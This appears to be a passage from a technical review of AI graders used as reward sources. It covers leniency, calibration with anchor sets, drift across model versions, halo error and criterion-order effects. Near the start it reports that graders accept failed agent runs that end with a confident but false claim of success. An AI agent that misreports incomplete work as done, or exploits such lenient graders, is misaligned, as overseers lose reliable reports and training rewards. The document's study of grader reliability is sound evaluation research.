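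Accepting an incomplete task made up two-thirds of all errors and was the most common error for every grader. Across all graders, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one. Even for the strongest graders, the ratio was about two to one. Some graders were exceptions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which rejected 19% of successes and accepted 13% of failures.

The leniency seems to come from graders relying on the agent's own account. Removing the written record of thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than rerunning the same grader does. A grader can therefore easily accept a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which graders treat a long series of actions as proof of completion even if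 none of them changed anything.

Leniency on a yes-or-no verdict can badly distort an average. The small open model Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successful runs but also 53.7% of the failed ones. About 43% of the runs were real successes, so this grader would report a success rate of about 74%. A developer who knows both acceptance rates from an anchor set can undo this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends for AI graders:

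$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Here $q$ is the share of runs that the grader accepts, $s$ is the share of real successes it accepts and $f$ is the share of real failures it accepts. The estimated true success rate $p$ is (0.74 − 0.537) / (0.998 − 0.537), or about 0.43 with unrounded inputs. The correction fixes the average but doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, and a policy in training gets its reward from individual verdicts.

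Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was a grader in both studies, was the harshest grader of the Portuguese essays, but it accepted 97.5% of the successful agent runs and about 20% of the failed ones. On the 284 hardest runs, it accepted more than half of the failures. Severity therefore depends on both the grader and the task, so AI graders can be harsh in one study and lenient in another.

This is probably partly because different tasks make different mistakes easy. An essay's faults are on the page, and a grader following the rubric looks for them. Trained raters learn from practice how many points to deduct for each fault, but a prompt conveys this convention only partly. In an agent's run, the fault is often something that did not happen, and a grader that overlooks it won't deduct points for it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports both kinds of error in one team's systems. The graders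 overlooked serious bugs in tidy code, but they also failed an agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

Uneven use of the scale also matters. A grader might move every score on a 10-point scale halfway towards 6, so that work that deserves a 4 gets a 5 and work that deserves an 8 gets a 7. This grader would look lenient on a weak set of responses and harsh on a strong one. If a policy improved during training, the grader would appear to turn from lenient to harsh even though it had not changed.

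Real graders differ in how they use scales. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this kind of compression in scores for student essays. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen models gave most mathematics solutions close to 10 out of 10, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models spread their scores for the same solutions across the range. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that most AI graders scored lower than workers did, but a Llama model gave almost everything an 8. In *JudgeSense* (2026), 13 of the 25 graders used all five points of a coherence scale and the other 12 used four.

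### Correcting the offset

The simplest correction is to subtract the grader's average difference on the anchor set from all its later scores. Sunkavalli tested this on 200 random splits of the Portuguese essays, each time calibrating on some essays and measuring the error on 400 others. Without calibration, the typical error averaged 191 points across the graders. It fell to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first 10.

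More elaborate corrections added little. Linear equating, which adjusts the spread of the scores as well as their average, reduced the error to 154 with 100 anchors, but the difference from simple subtraction was within the uncertainty. A third method, which matches the two sets of scores percentile by percentile, did worse at 178 because it fitted noise in the small sample.

The remaining error is large because subtraction can't change the order in which a grader ranks the essays. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. Calibration on 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but the grader then wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit with 17 graders of news summaries. Even after the paper's model accounted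 for severity, the graders and the human raters had trouble with different cases. The graders' scores were especially erratic for a summary's consistency with its source.

Subtracting a constant also fails if the offset varies with quality. On the Portuguese essays, the graders scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this pattern is regression to the mean, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that a person overrated by chance, and any second rater will tend to score those lower.

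To remove this illusion, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's scores and measured the graders against the other person's. The graders still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. A developer with two human scores per anchor can run the same check, which is a good reason to pay for the second score.

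### Detecting drift

A correction is valid only while the grader stays the same. Human raters become harsher or more lenient over time, and hosted models change when a provider updates them. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays, and severity shifted in all five:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
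| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates changed severity in opposite directions, so a developer cannot assume that newer models are stricter. A team that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 without noticing would see scores fall by 133 points with no change in the essays. Agreement with human scores also clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same when severity shifted.

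Regrading a few anchor essays detects a shift more directly. If both versions of the grader score the same essays, differences in essay quality cancel out, and a paired t-test can show whether the average score has changed. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the fifth, a 19-point shift, needed about 100. It needed more because the standard error of the average difference shrinks only with the square root of the number of essays. If the difference between versions varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest Sunkavalli reports, the standard error is 10.5 points with 20 essays and 4.7 with 100.

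A change in the average is not the only thing that can go wrong. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score proposals for machine-learning research. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

| What changes | Sign in the anchor scores | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the average | Scores move up or down together | Recalibrate | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations |
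| The ranking | Proposals swap places more often than when one version grades twice | Rescore everything with the new version, or keep the old one | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones |
| The ability to discriminate | Most proposals get the same score | Do not use the new version | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals one score |

The Mistral model still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so someone who read a few of its explanations might not have noticed anything wrong. Someone who looked only at its average score would have concluded only that it had become more lenient. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend checking for identical scores first, then for changes in ranking, and then for a shift in the average. Their check takes about 200 grader calls. They set its thresholds after seeing some of the data, so the exact values are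 provisional.

These comparisons assume that the developer knows when the model changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises rerunning a fixed set after any change of provider, version, numerical precision or sampling settings, but a provider may not announce such changes. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, instead regrades anchors continuously, for companies that use a grader to monitor an AI product. When the product's scores fall, either the product has become worse or the grader has become harsher. The anchors and their human labels are fixed, so only a change in the grader can alter the gap between its anchor scores and those labels.

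Checking for drift after every new score requires a different statistical test. A test at the usual 5% level has a small chance of a false alarm each time it is run, so repeating it makes a false alarm more likely. In Li's simulations, testing after every score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's replacement works like a series of bets that the gap has moved, starting with a stake of 1 and placing one bet for each regraded anchor. An alarm is raised if the stake reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of the stake ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitoring lasts. With five criteria and two possible directions there are ten such stakes, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%; the observed rate was 3%.

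Detecting small shifts still takes many anchors. One real change of grader, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, raised scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one regraded for every 20 new items, Li's method detected this change in only 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one regraded for every five new items, it detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries.

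A fixed anchor set can miss a grader's errors on a new kind of response, because the grader may still score the old responses consistently. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people check about 300 fresh items every week, with extra weight on recent additions to the catalogue. A developer training a policy can do the same by having people periodically score some of the policy's latest responses and adding them to the anchor set.

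## Measuring halo in an AI grader

A developer can use four tests to check whether one impression influences all of a grader's scores. The tests differ mainly in how well they separate halo error from true halo, the correlation between qualities that actually occur together.

| Test | What it needs | What else could explain a high result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlations between criteria | Grader and expert scores for the same responses | The qualities really go together |
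| Correlations that remain after modelling quality and severity | Scores from several graders for the same responses | The grader has a different but defensible view of the whole response |
| Factor analysis | Scores on every criterion for a few hundred responses | The qualities really go together |
| Controlled edits | Pairs of responses that differ in one quality | The edit damaged a second quality by accident |

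Raw correlations are the weakest evidence and controlled edits the strongest, because only an edit changes one quality and leaves the others alone.

### Raw correlations between criteria

The simplest test is to correlate the grader's scores for each pair of criteria, then do the same with expert scores for the same responses. The expert scores provide a baseline, because even careful experts produce high correlations. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former management consultants scored 210 reports by AI research agents on five criteria. Another expert had revised the rubric so that the criteria would not overlap, but the average correlation between them was still 0.60. The correlations ranged from 0.45, between data accuracy and format, to 0.74, between data accuracy and calculation precision.

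Some of this is surely true halo, since a wrong figure can spoil both the data and the calculations. But one consultant scored all five criteria for each report, so the correlations also include the consultants' own halo error. A grader that reached 0.60 on these reports would match the experts but could still have halo error. A better reference would come from different experts scoring different criteria, so that no single person's impression of a report could link, for example, its accuracy and clarity scores.

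The most extreme result comes from an early version of GPT-4. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) tested it on SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Experts had scored each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. GPT-4 scored all four criteria in a single answer, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, so one score predicts 96% of the variance in the other. The experts' scores for the same two criteria had a correlation of 0.315.

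Stureborg and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. A language model writes one token at a time, so each score in its answer depends partly on the scores it has already written. The expert figure may also understate the true correlation, because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with other scores.

A second experiment moved coherence to different places in the list, this time with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model's rank correlation with the experts on coherence was 0.400 when it scored coherence first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when last. This fits the anchoring explanation, but the decline is small and uneven, and the experiment covers only one criterion and one model.

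Raw correlations can also miss halo error completely. In the invented example below, two graders give yes-or-no verdicts on the accuracy and clarity of 100 answers. Both judge accuracy perfectly. The table shows how many answers each grader marks as clear:

| What trusted labels say about the answers | Number of answers | Grader A marks as clear | Grader B marks as clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and clear | 40 | 40 | 34 |
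| Accurate but unclear | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Inaccurate but clear | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Inaccurate and unclear | 40 | 0 | 6 |

Both graders mark 40 of the 50 accurate answers as clear, and 10 of the 50 inaccurate ones. The correlation between each grader's accuracy and clarity verdicts is therefore (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50), or 0.60. The trusted labels have the same correlation, so comparing the graders' correlations with the experts' would not reveal a problem.

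However, Grader B's clarity verdicts depend on whether the answer is accurate. It marks 60% of accurate but unclear answers as clear, compared with 15% of inaccurate, unclear ones. For the clear answers, the figures are 85% and 40%. Accuracy therefore raises the chance of a "clear" verdict by 45 percentage points, whether or not the answer is clear. Grader B's other mistakes happen to cancel the effect on the correlation.

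A developer with an anchor set can run the same check by comparing responses that have the same trusted clarity score but different trusted accuracy scores. If the grader's clarity scores differ between these responses, the grader probably has halo error.

### Correlations after modelling quality and severity

A fitted Rasch model predicts a score for each response on each criterion. The difference between the actual score and the prediction, divided by its expected spread, is the standardised residual:

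$$z_{nd} = \frac{x_{nd} - E_{nd}}{\sqrt{V_{nd}}}$$

Here $x_{nd}$ is the grader's score for response $n$ on criterion $d$, and $E_{nd}$ and $V_{nd}$ are the mean and variance that the model predicts for that score. Suppose a grader's favorable overall impression of an essay raises its scores for content, vocabulary and grammar above the model's predictions. All three residuals are then positive. If this happens with many essays, the residuals for different criteria correlate, and the average of these correlations is the grader's residual halo.

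Sunkavalli calculated residual halo for the twelve graders of Portuguese essays. Their raw correlations were between 0.48 and 0.79, but their residual halo was between 0.15 and 0.49, averaging 0.26. Halo did not increase with severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest grader, had a residual halo of 0.20, while Nova 2 Lite, whose average score was closest to the human one, had the most, at 0.49.

The comparison with people changed direction during the study. Sunkavalli had planned to compare these figures with those of trained raters who had scored two sets of English essays on several criteria. The raters' residual halo was between 0 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, so the AI graders looked slightly worse on average. But the essays, languages and criteria all differed. Sunkavalli therefore had AI graders score the English essays on the same criteria as the people, and fitted one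 model to all the scores for each set:

| Essays | Residual halo of AI graders | Median | Residual halo of the two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 (long narratives) | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Of the two human raters on each set, the one with more halo had at least as much as any AI grader. Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that AI graders have more halo than trained raters, but calls the question unresolved, partly because this check came after the first result was known.

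The human figures also show that the measure is fragile. They rose from at most 0.26 in the first analysis to at least 0.36 in the second, although the people's scores had not changed. Much of the rise probably comes from how the model estimates an essay's quality. When only two people score an essay, each supplies half the evidence about its quality, so half of a person's mistaken impression becomes part of the estimate. When eleven AI graders are added, one person's impression hardly affects the estimate and stays in the residuals.

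For example, suppose raters score five criteria, and the variance of their personal impressions of an essay is 0.6 times the variance of their mistakes on a single criterion. If the quality estimate is the average of all the scores, a rater's residual halo is about 0.17 with two raters and 0.35 with thirteen. This effect also gives AI graders an advantage in a joint analysis. If all eleven share the same mistaken impression of an essay, the model attributes most of it to quality.

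Sunkavalli also tested a remedy by having six of the cheaper models grade 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with a separate call for each criterion. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This is good evidence that separate calls reduce halo, because the models and essays stayed the same.

Lower correlations between criteria scored in separate calls are limited evidence that the scores became more accurate. Separate calls also vary randomly and independently of one another, which lowers correlations even if the grader's judgement is no better. A developer who tries separate calls should also check the scores for each criterion against trusted scores.

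### Factor analysis

An average correlation does not show which criteria a grader confuses. Factor analysis addresses this by looking for a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could produce the observed correlations. With one factor, the model for a score is

$$x_{nd} = \lambda_d f_n + u_{nd}$$

Here $f_n$ is the position of response $n$ on the factor, the loading $\lambda_d$ is how strongly criterion $d$ depends on the factor, and $u_{nd}$ is the part of the score specific to that criterion. If every criterion has a high loading on one factor, the grader has mostly repeated one verdict. If accuracy and completeness depend on one factor, and style and clarity on another, the grader distinguishes content from presentation but little else. The developer can use the loadings to see which criterion descriptions to rewrite or merge.

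A related method, principal component analysis, gives a quick estimate of how much the scores have in common. If $K$ criteria all correlate equally at $r$, their main shared dimension accounts for this share of the variance:

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

For five criteria, a correlation of 0.93 gives 94%, and a correlation of 0.60 gives 68%.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found correlations at the upper end of this range on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions in which a grader compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. Four graders, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, gave verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, plus an overall verdict, in a single pass. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. The factor loadings were similar for all four graders and showed little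 separation between the criteria.

The main text does not state whether these correlations compare single answers or the average scores of whole models. Averaging over 500 questions removes most of the quirks of single answers and leaves the gap between strong and weak models. A strong model's answers tend to be more correct, more complete and better written, so its averages will be high on every criterion even if the grader has no halo error. Such averages are of little use for GRPO, which compares single answers to the same prompt.

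Another result in the paper suggests that the correlations may come from averages. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict each overall verdict from its five criterion scores. The scores left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. If one general impression had determined all of a grader's scores for an answer, the criterion scores should have predicted the overall verdict well.

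They also scored the criteria separately. The raw scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the models did not, so they conclude that scoring everything in one pass did not cause the problems they found. The unchanged ranking does not settle whether separate scoring reduces halo, because the correlations between criteria can fall without affecting the ranking.

A single dominant factor is weak evidence of halo error, because expert scores can also look almost one-dimensional. Asthana and colleagues suggest that their consultants' scores reflect two or three factors, though they did not run a factor analysis. Principal component analysis of their published correlations gives one dimension with 68% of the variance. Every other dimension accounts for less variance than a single criterion does, so only the first meets a common rule of thumb for keeping dimensions.

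### Controlled edits

An edit test starts with a good response and damages one quality while leaving the others intact. The grader scores both versions on every criterion. With $N$ such pairs, the average fall in the score for criterion $k$ after damage to quality $j$ is

$$\Delta_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[s_k(x_n) - s_k\!\left(\tilde{x}_n^{(j)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x_n$ is the original response, $\tilde{x}_n^{(j)}$ is the damaged version and $s_k$ is the grader's score on criterion $k$. Ideally, damage to one quality lowers only the score for that quality. In the invented example, an edit that made accurate answers inaccurate without affecting their clarity should cut Grader B's rate of "clear" verdicts by 45 percentage points and leave Grader A's unchanged.

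*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed early test of this kind. The test applies each of 18 types of edit to 1,000 texts. One text summarises a conversation in which Josh wants to buy a tablet. One edit damages its coherence by putting the sentences in the wrong order. Another damages its grammar by adding spelling mistakes. A third makes the summary contradict the conversation by changing the tablet to a smartphone.

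Some criteria legitimately include others, so Hu and colleagues first arranged 11 qualities in a hierarchy. A spelling mistake should lower the score for fluency as well as grammar, because fluency includes grammar, but it should not lower the score for informativeness. GPT-4 wrote the edited texts, and people checked a sample to make sure the edits had the intended effect.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, then scored the texts on one criterion at a time. Edits also changed scores that they should not have affected, even with GPT-4. Earlier scores in the same answer cannot explain this, because each prompt asked about only one criterion. Other qualities of the text must have influenced the scores, so scoring each criterion in a separate call can't fully remove halo.

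In a preliminary study of the SummEval summaries, GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion sometimes agreed better with human scores for a different criterion than with human scores for the same one. Its explanations also mentioned qualities other than the one it was scoring. Anyone who has human scores can check for this with little extra work. A grader's clarity scores, for example, should agree better with human clarity scores than with human accuracy scores.

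An edit test needs a control, because a grader may change its scores when only the wording changes, or even when nothing does. A developer can measure these changes by including harmless rewordings and grading some unchanged responses twice. The test also needs enough pairs of original and edited responses to detect a small effect. If the change in score varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 200 pairs give a standard error of about 0.035 points, small enough to detect an average fall of 0.1 points.

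People should also check the edits, since an edit meant to damage one quality can damage others. A false sentence in a medical answer may contradict the next sentence and make the answer less coherent as well as less accurate. Test edits are also often cruder than the differences between a policy's real responses, so an effect may differ in size between the test and training.

### Why the findings differ

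Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, used the same SummEval summaries as Stureborg and colleagues but came to a very different conclusion. Their graders were two newer open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. They used a separate prompt to get the score for each criterion. To measure how far a grader treated two criteria as the same, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha between its scores on the two. Alpha is 1 if the scores are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

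The average alpha was 0.05 for the experts, 0.10 for Gemma, 0.06 for Qwen and 0.45 for untrained crowd workers. Haldar and colleagues conclude that the two models distinguish the criteria about as clearly as experts do.

However, a low alpha does not rule out a high correlation, because alpha also falls when two criteria have different average scores. Suppose three summaries get 3, 4 and 5 for coherence and 1, 2 and 3 for fluency. The correlation is 1, but ordinal alpha, the version the study used, is about −0.05. A difference in averages probably lowered alpha in the study too, because both models were harsh on fluency. The median expert score for fluency was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma gave the same score as the experts to only 13% of summaries and Qwen to 25%, and when their scores differed from the experts', they were usually lower.

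The models also grouped the criteria differently from the experts, so a grader can distinguish between criteria and still not measure the right things. The experts' scores for consistency and fluency agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.43, but Gemma's had an alpha of −0.42. Gemma's scores agreed most on coherence and fluency, with an alpha of 0.53, while the experts' alpha for that pair was −0.17.

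Some of the loss may happen when the model writes its score. Haldar and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity just before they wrote the score. In seven of eight cases, the classifiers predicted the expert ratings better than the score did. Poor scores on a criterion therefore do not prove that the model failed to detect the quality being scored.

The studies used different graders, calls and statistics:

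| Study | Graders | Calls | Statistic | Result for AI graders | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stureborg and colleagues | GPT-4 | Joint | Correlation between coherence and consistency | 0.979 | 0.315 |
| Feuer and colleagues | Four models | Joint | Rank correlations | Above 0.93 for most pairs | – |
| Sunkavalli, English essays | Eleven models | Joint | Residual correlation | Median 0.19 and 0.37 | 0.36 to 0.59 |
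| Sunkavalli, Portuguese essays | Six cheaper models | Joint, then separate | Residual correlation | Median 0.31, then 0.16 | – |
| Haldar and colleagues | Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 | Separate | Average alpha | 0.10 and 0.06 | 0.05 |

These results are not on a common scale, and the choice of statistic alone can make a rater look independent or heavily influenced by halo. The trained raters of the English essays had raw correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 in Sunkavalli's data, but residual correlations of 0 to 0.26 in one analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 in the other.

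Whether criteria are scored together or in separate calls explains some of the remaining difference. The highest correlations come from graders that scored everything at once. Sunkavalli found that separate calls can reduce residual halo when the models stay the same, but Hu and colleagues still found confusion between criteria with separate prompts.

Newer models may also be better at separating criteria, but the evidence is weak. No study in the table compares old and new models on SummEval with the same calls and the same statistic. Sunkavalli's Portuguese results include several generations of the same model families and show no steady improvement. Residual halo fell from 0.38 to 0.16 between Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 0.25 to 0.49 between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. It barely changed across three versions of Claude Sonnet.

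A published figure is therefore a poor guide to a different grader or rubric. A developer who can run only one test should use controlled edits on their own rubric, with the exact grader call that will produce the reward.

### Learned reward models

A reward model with one output per attribute can learn halo error from its training labels, even though it has no earlier written scores to anchor on. HelpSteer2, a widely used public dataset, contains about 20,000 responses that people rated on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. If an annotator's general impression of a response influences all of its ratings, a model trained to predict those ratings will learn that influence too. Testing the model on more ratings from the same annotators won't reveal the problem, because those ratings contain the same error.

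ArmoRM, another well-known model, scores 19 attributes from several datasets and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. The correlations between its scores are harder to interpret, because each dataset may have its own raters, instructions and halo error.

Comparing correlations between a model's outputs with those between its labels can also mislead, because random mistakes in the labels weaken the labels' correlations. A good model predicts only the consistent part of each label, so its outputs should correlate more strongly than the labels do. Suppose the labels for two attributes correlate at 0.50, and 70% of the variance in each is consistent. Perfect predictions of the consistent parts would correlate at 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.71, without any halo beyond what the labels already contain. A developer should correct for noise in the labels before attributing a higher correlation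 to the model.

The model's design can tie the attributes together as well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a model with one output for overall preference and others for the HelpSteer2 attributes. All the outputs use the same internal representation of the response. Under certain assumptions, Zhang and colleagues proved that

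$$\bar r_{\text{attributes}} \ge c \, r_{\text{overall}} - \varepsilon$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{attributes}}$ is the average of the attribute scores, $r_{\text{overall}}$ is the overall score, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. If $c$ is positive, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average for the attributes. The bound is deliberate, because overall preferences are much easier to collect than attribute ratings. In one comparison, the joint training raised the attribute outputs' score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, from 66.0 to 79.9. But RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better response, not whether its attribute scores measure different qualities. The bound applies only to the average of the attribute scores, so it does not prove that halo error affects each score.

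Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. Their model, trained on labels from two larger models, gives scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. They removed the part of each output and each label that the other four criteria could predict. The remainder of each output still correlated with the remainder of its label, at 0.59 to 0.79, so each output carries some information about its own criterion.

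Wang and colleagues also ran controlled edits on 200 responses, with people checking and correcting the damaged versions. Each edit lowered the output for its own criterion the most:

| Damaged quality | Fall in its own score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 |
| Compliance | 0.633 |
| Clarity | 0.929 |
| Coverage | 0.140 |
| Fidelity | 0.174 |

However, edits that damaged clarity also lowered the compliance score by 0.858, more than the edits that targeted compliance did. Some of this drop may be legitimate, because the compliance criteria include following instructions about structure and format, and muddled text can violate those instructions. The reward is the average of the five scores, so a loss of 0.929 in clarity alone should lower it by 0.19. With the drop in compliance, the reward falls by at least 0.36, provided the other three scores did not rise.

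## Testing whether order changes the scores

When one grader call covers several criteria or several responses, the way the prompt arranges them can change the scores. A criterion's place in the rubric may matter, and so may the other criteria in the call or the responses and scores that the grader saw earlier. A developer can test each possibility by changing one thing and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed:

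| Question | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Does a criterion's place matter? | The response and the set of criteria | The order of the criteria |
| Do the other criteria matter? | The response, the criterion and its place | The other criteria in the call |
| Do earlier responses or scores matter? | The response and the rubric | What the grader sees before the response |

Like controlled edits, these tests need a baseline of repeated gradings and harmless rewordings. Repeats alone are not enough if the grader always picks its most likely answer, because two runs will then be almost identical. A change in scores counts as an order effect only if it exceeds the variation in this baseline.

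Suppose a grader gives yes-or-no verdicts on the clarity of 200 responses, once with clarity first in the rubric and once with clarity last. If 22 verdicts change from yes to no and 8 from no to yes, 15% of the verdicts have changed, and the share of "yes" verdicts has fallen by 7 percentage points. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than 2% of the time. If 15 verdicts had changed in each direction, the share of "yes" verdicts would have stayed the same, even though just as many verdicts changed. A developer should therefore report both the percentage of verdicts that changed and the shift in the share of "yes" verdicts.

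### A criterion's place in the rubric

Kim tested whether criterion order changes human raters' scores. Eleven newly trained Korean raters scored 30 English essays from 1 to 7 on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. They scored the essays three times, at least a week apart, with the criteria in a standard order, in reverse and in random order. The rating software showed one criterion at a time and did not let the raters go back.

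The average correlation between criteria was 0.76 in the standard order, 0.79 in reverse and 0.74 in random order, so random order reduced halo slightly. Organisation scores averaged 3.47 and 3.49 in the two fixed orders, but 3.26 in random order.

Kim's explanation is that both fixed orders put similar criteria next to each other, with content beside organisation and vocabulary beside language use, so an impression formed on one criterion carries over to the next. Random order often separates these pairs. If this is right, a criterion's score depends more on which criterion comes just before it than on how far down the list it is.

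Four experienced teachers had already scored the same essays on one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions. Their scores on different criteria had an average correlation of 0.39. Scoring this way is close to isolated grading, but the teachers also had more experience than the new raters, so the separate sessions may not fully explain the lower correlation.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of AI graders. Six open models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families scored 96 stories on six criteria and 400 news summaries on four. The prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion and forbade explanations. Each model scored the stories with the criteria in 12 different orders and the summaries with the criteria in 8, so that every criterion appeared in each position twice.

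Xu and colleagues ran a Friedman test for each grader and criterion. The test ranks the scores a text gets with the criterion in different positions, then checks whether some positions rank consistently higher across all the texts. The result was significant in 58 of 60 cases. The gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points, depending on the grader and the texts, and the largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries. These gaps slightly overstate the effect of order, because noise alone would make the highest average exceed the lowest.

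The effects followed no common rule, such as higher scores for whatever comes first. Qwen3.5-9B scored the stories' engagement 0.52 points above its usual level when it scored engagement first and 0.25 points below when it scored it fourth, but other graders had different patterns. Stureborg and colleagues found that a grader agreed less with experts on coherence when it scored coherence later. Given these differences between graders, that result may not apply to other models.

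In 6 of the 12 combinations of grader and dataset, averaging over different orders improved agreement with human scores more than repeating one order the same number of times. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, where the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.29. That is still low, so criterion order was not this grader's main problem. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

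The orders in this experiment cannot show whether a criterion's place matters or the criterion just before it. Xu and colleagues rotated the list forwards and backwards, so each criterion only ever followed one of the same two neighbours. A Williams square separates the two explanations by putting each criterion in each place once and directly after every other criterion once. Kim's order for the experienced teachers has this property:

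| Teacher | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content | Organisation | Language use | Vocabulary |
| 2 | Organisation | Vocabulary | Content | Language use |
| 3 | Vocabulary | Language use | Organisation | Content |
| 4 | Language use | Content | Vocabulary | Organisation |

A developer with four criteria can grade every response in these four orders, then compare each criterion's average score by its position and by which criterion came just before it. Li and Ding note in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) that such a square exists for every even number of items.

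### The order of the score descriptions

A rubric often lists a description for each possible score, from "Score 1" to "Score 5". Xu and colleagues also shuffled these descriptions within a single criterion. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so a grader unaffected by order would choose each position about 20% of the time. When grading the summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B chose all five almost equally often.

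Both Gemma models were more biased toward particular positions with two options than with five, so using only two options does not avoid the problem.

Shuffling the score descriptions also changed which of four candidate responses ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. These figures don't show how often reordering the criteria would change the top response, although the paper's discussion attributes changes in ranking to criteria order. Two of the three datasets behind the figures use a single overall score, so they have no criteria to reorder.

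Some of these changes may also come from ties. A grader that sees the same list ten times mostly gives the same whole number each time, so several responses can tie for first place. Averaging scores over ten shuffled lists produces fewer ties, so one of those responses may come out ahead.

Grading each criterion in a separate call prevents criterion-order effects, but the grader can still favour a score because of its place in the list of possible scores. A developer should test for the two effects separately.

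### The other criteria in the call

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether the verdict on one criterion depends on the rest of the rubric. The response stays the same throughout, and four operations change the list of criteria:

- Expansion compares the verdict on a criterion graded alone with the verdict on it in the full rubric.
- Subsetting compares a small set of criteria with a larger set that contains it.
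- Reordering shuffles the same set of criteria.
- Noise injection adds criteria from the rubrics of unrelated conversations.

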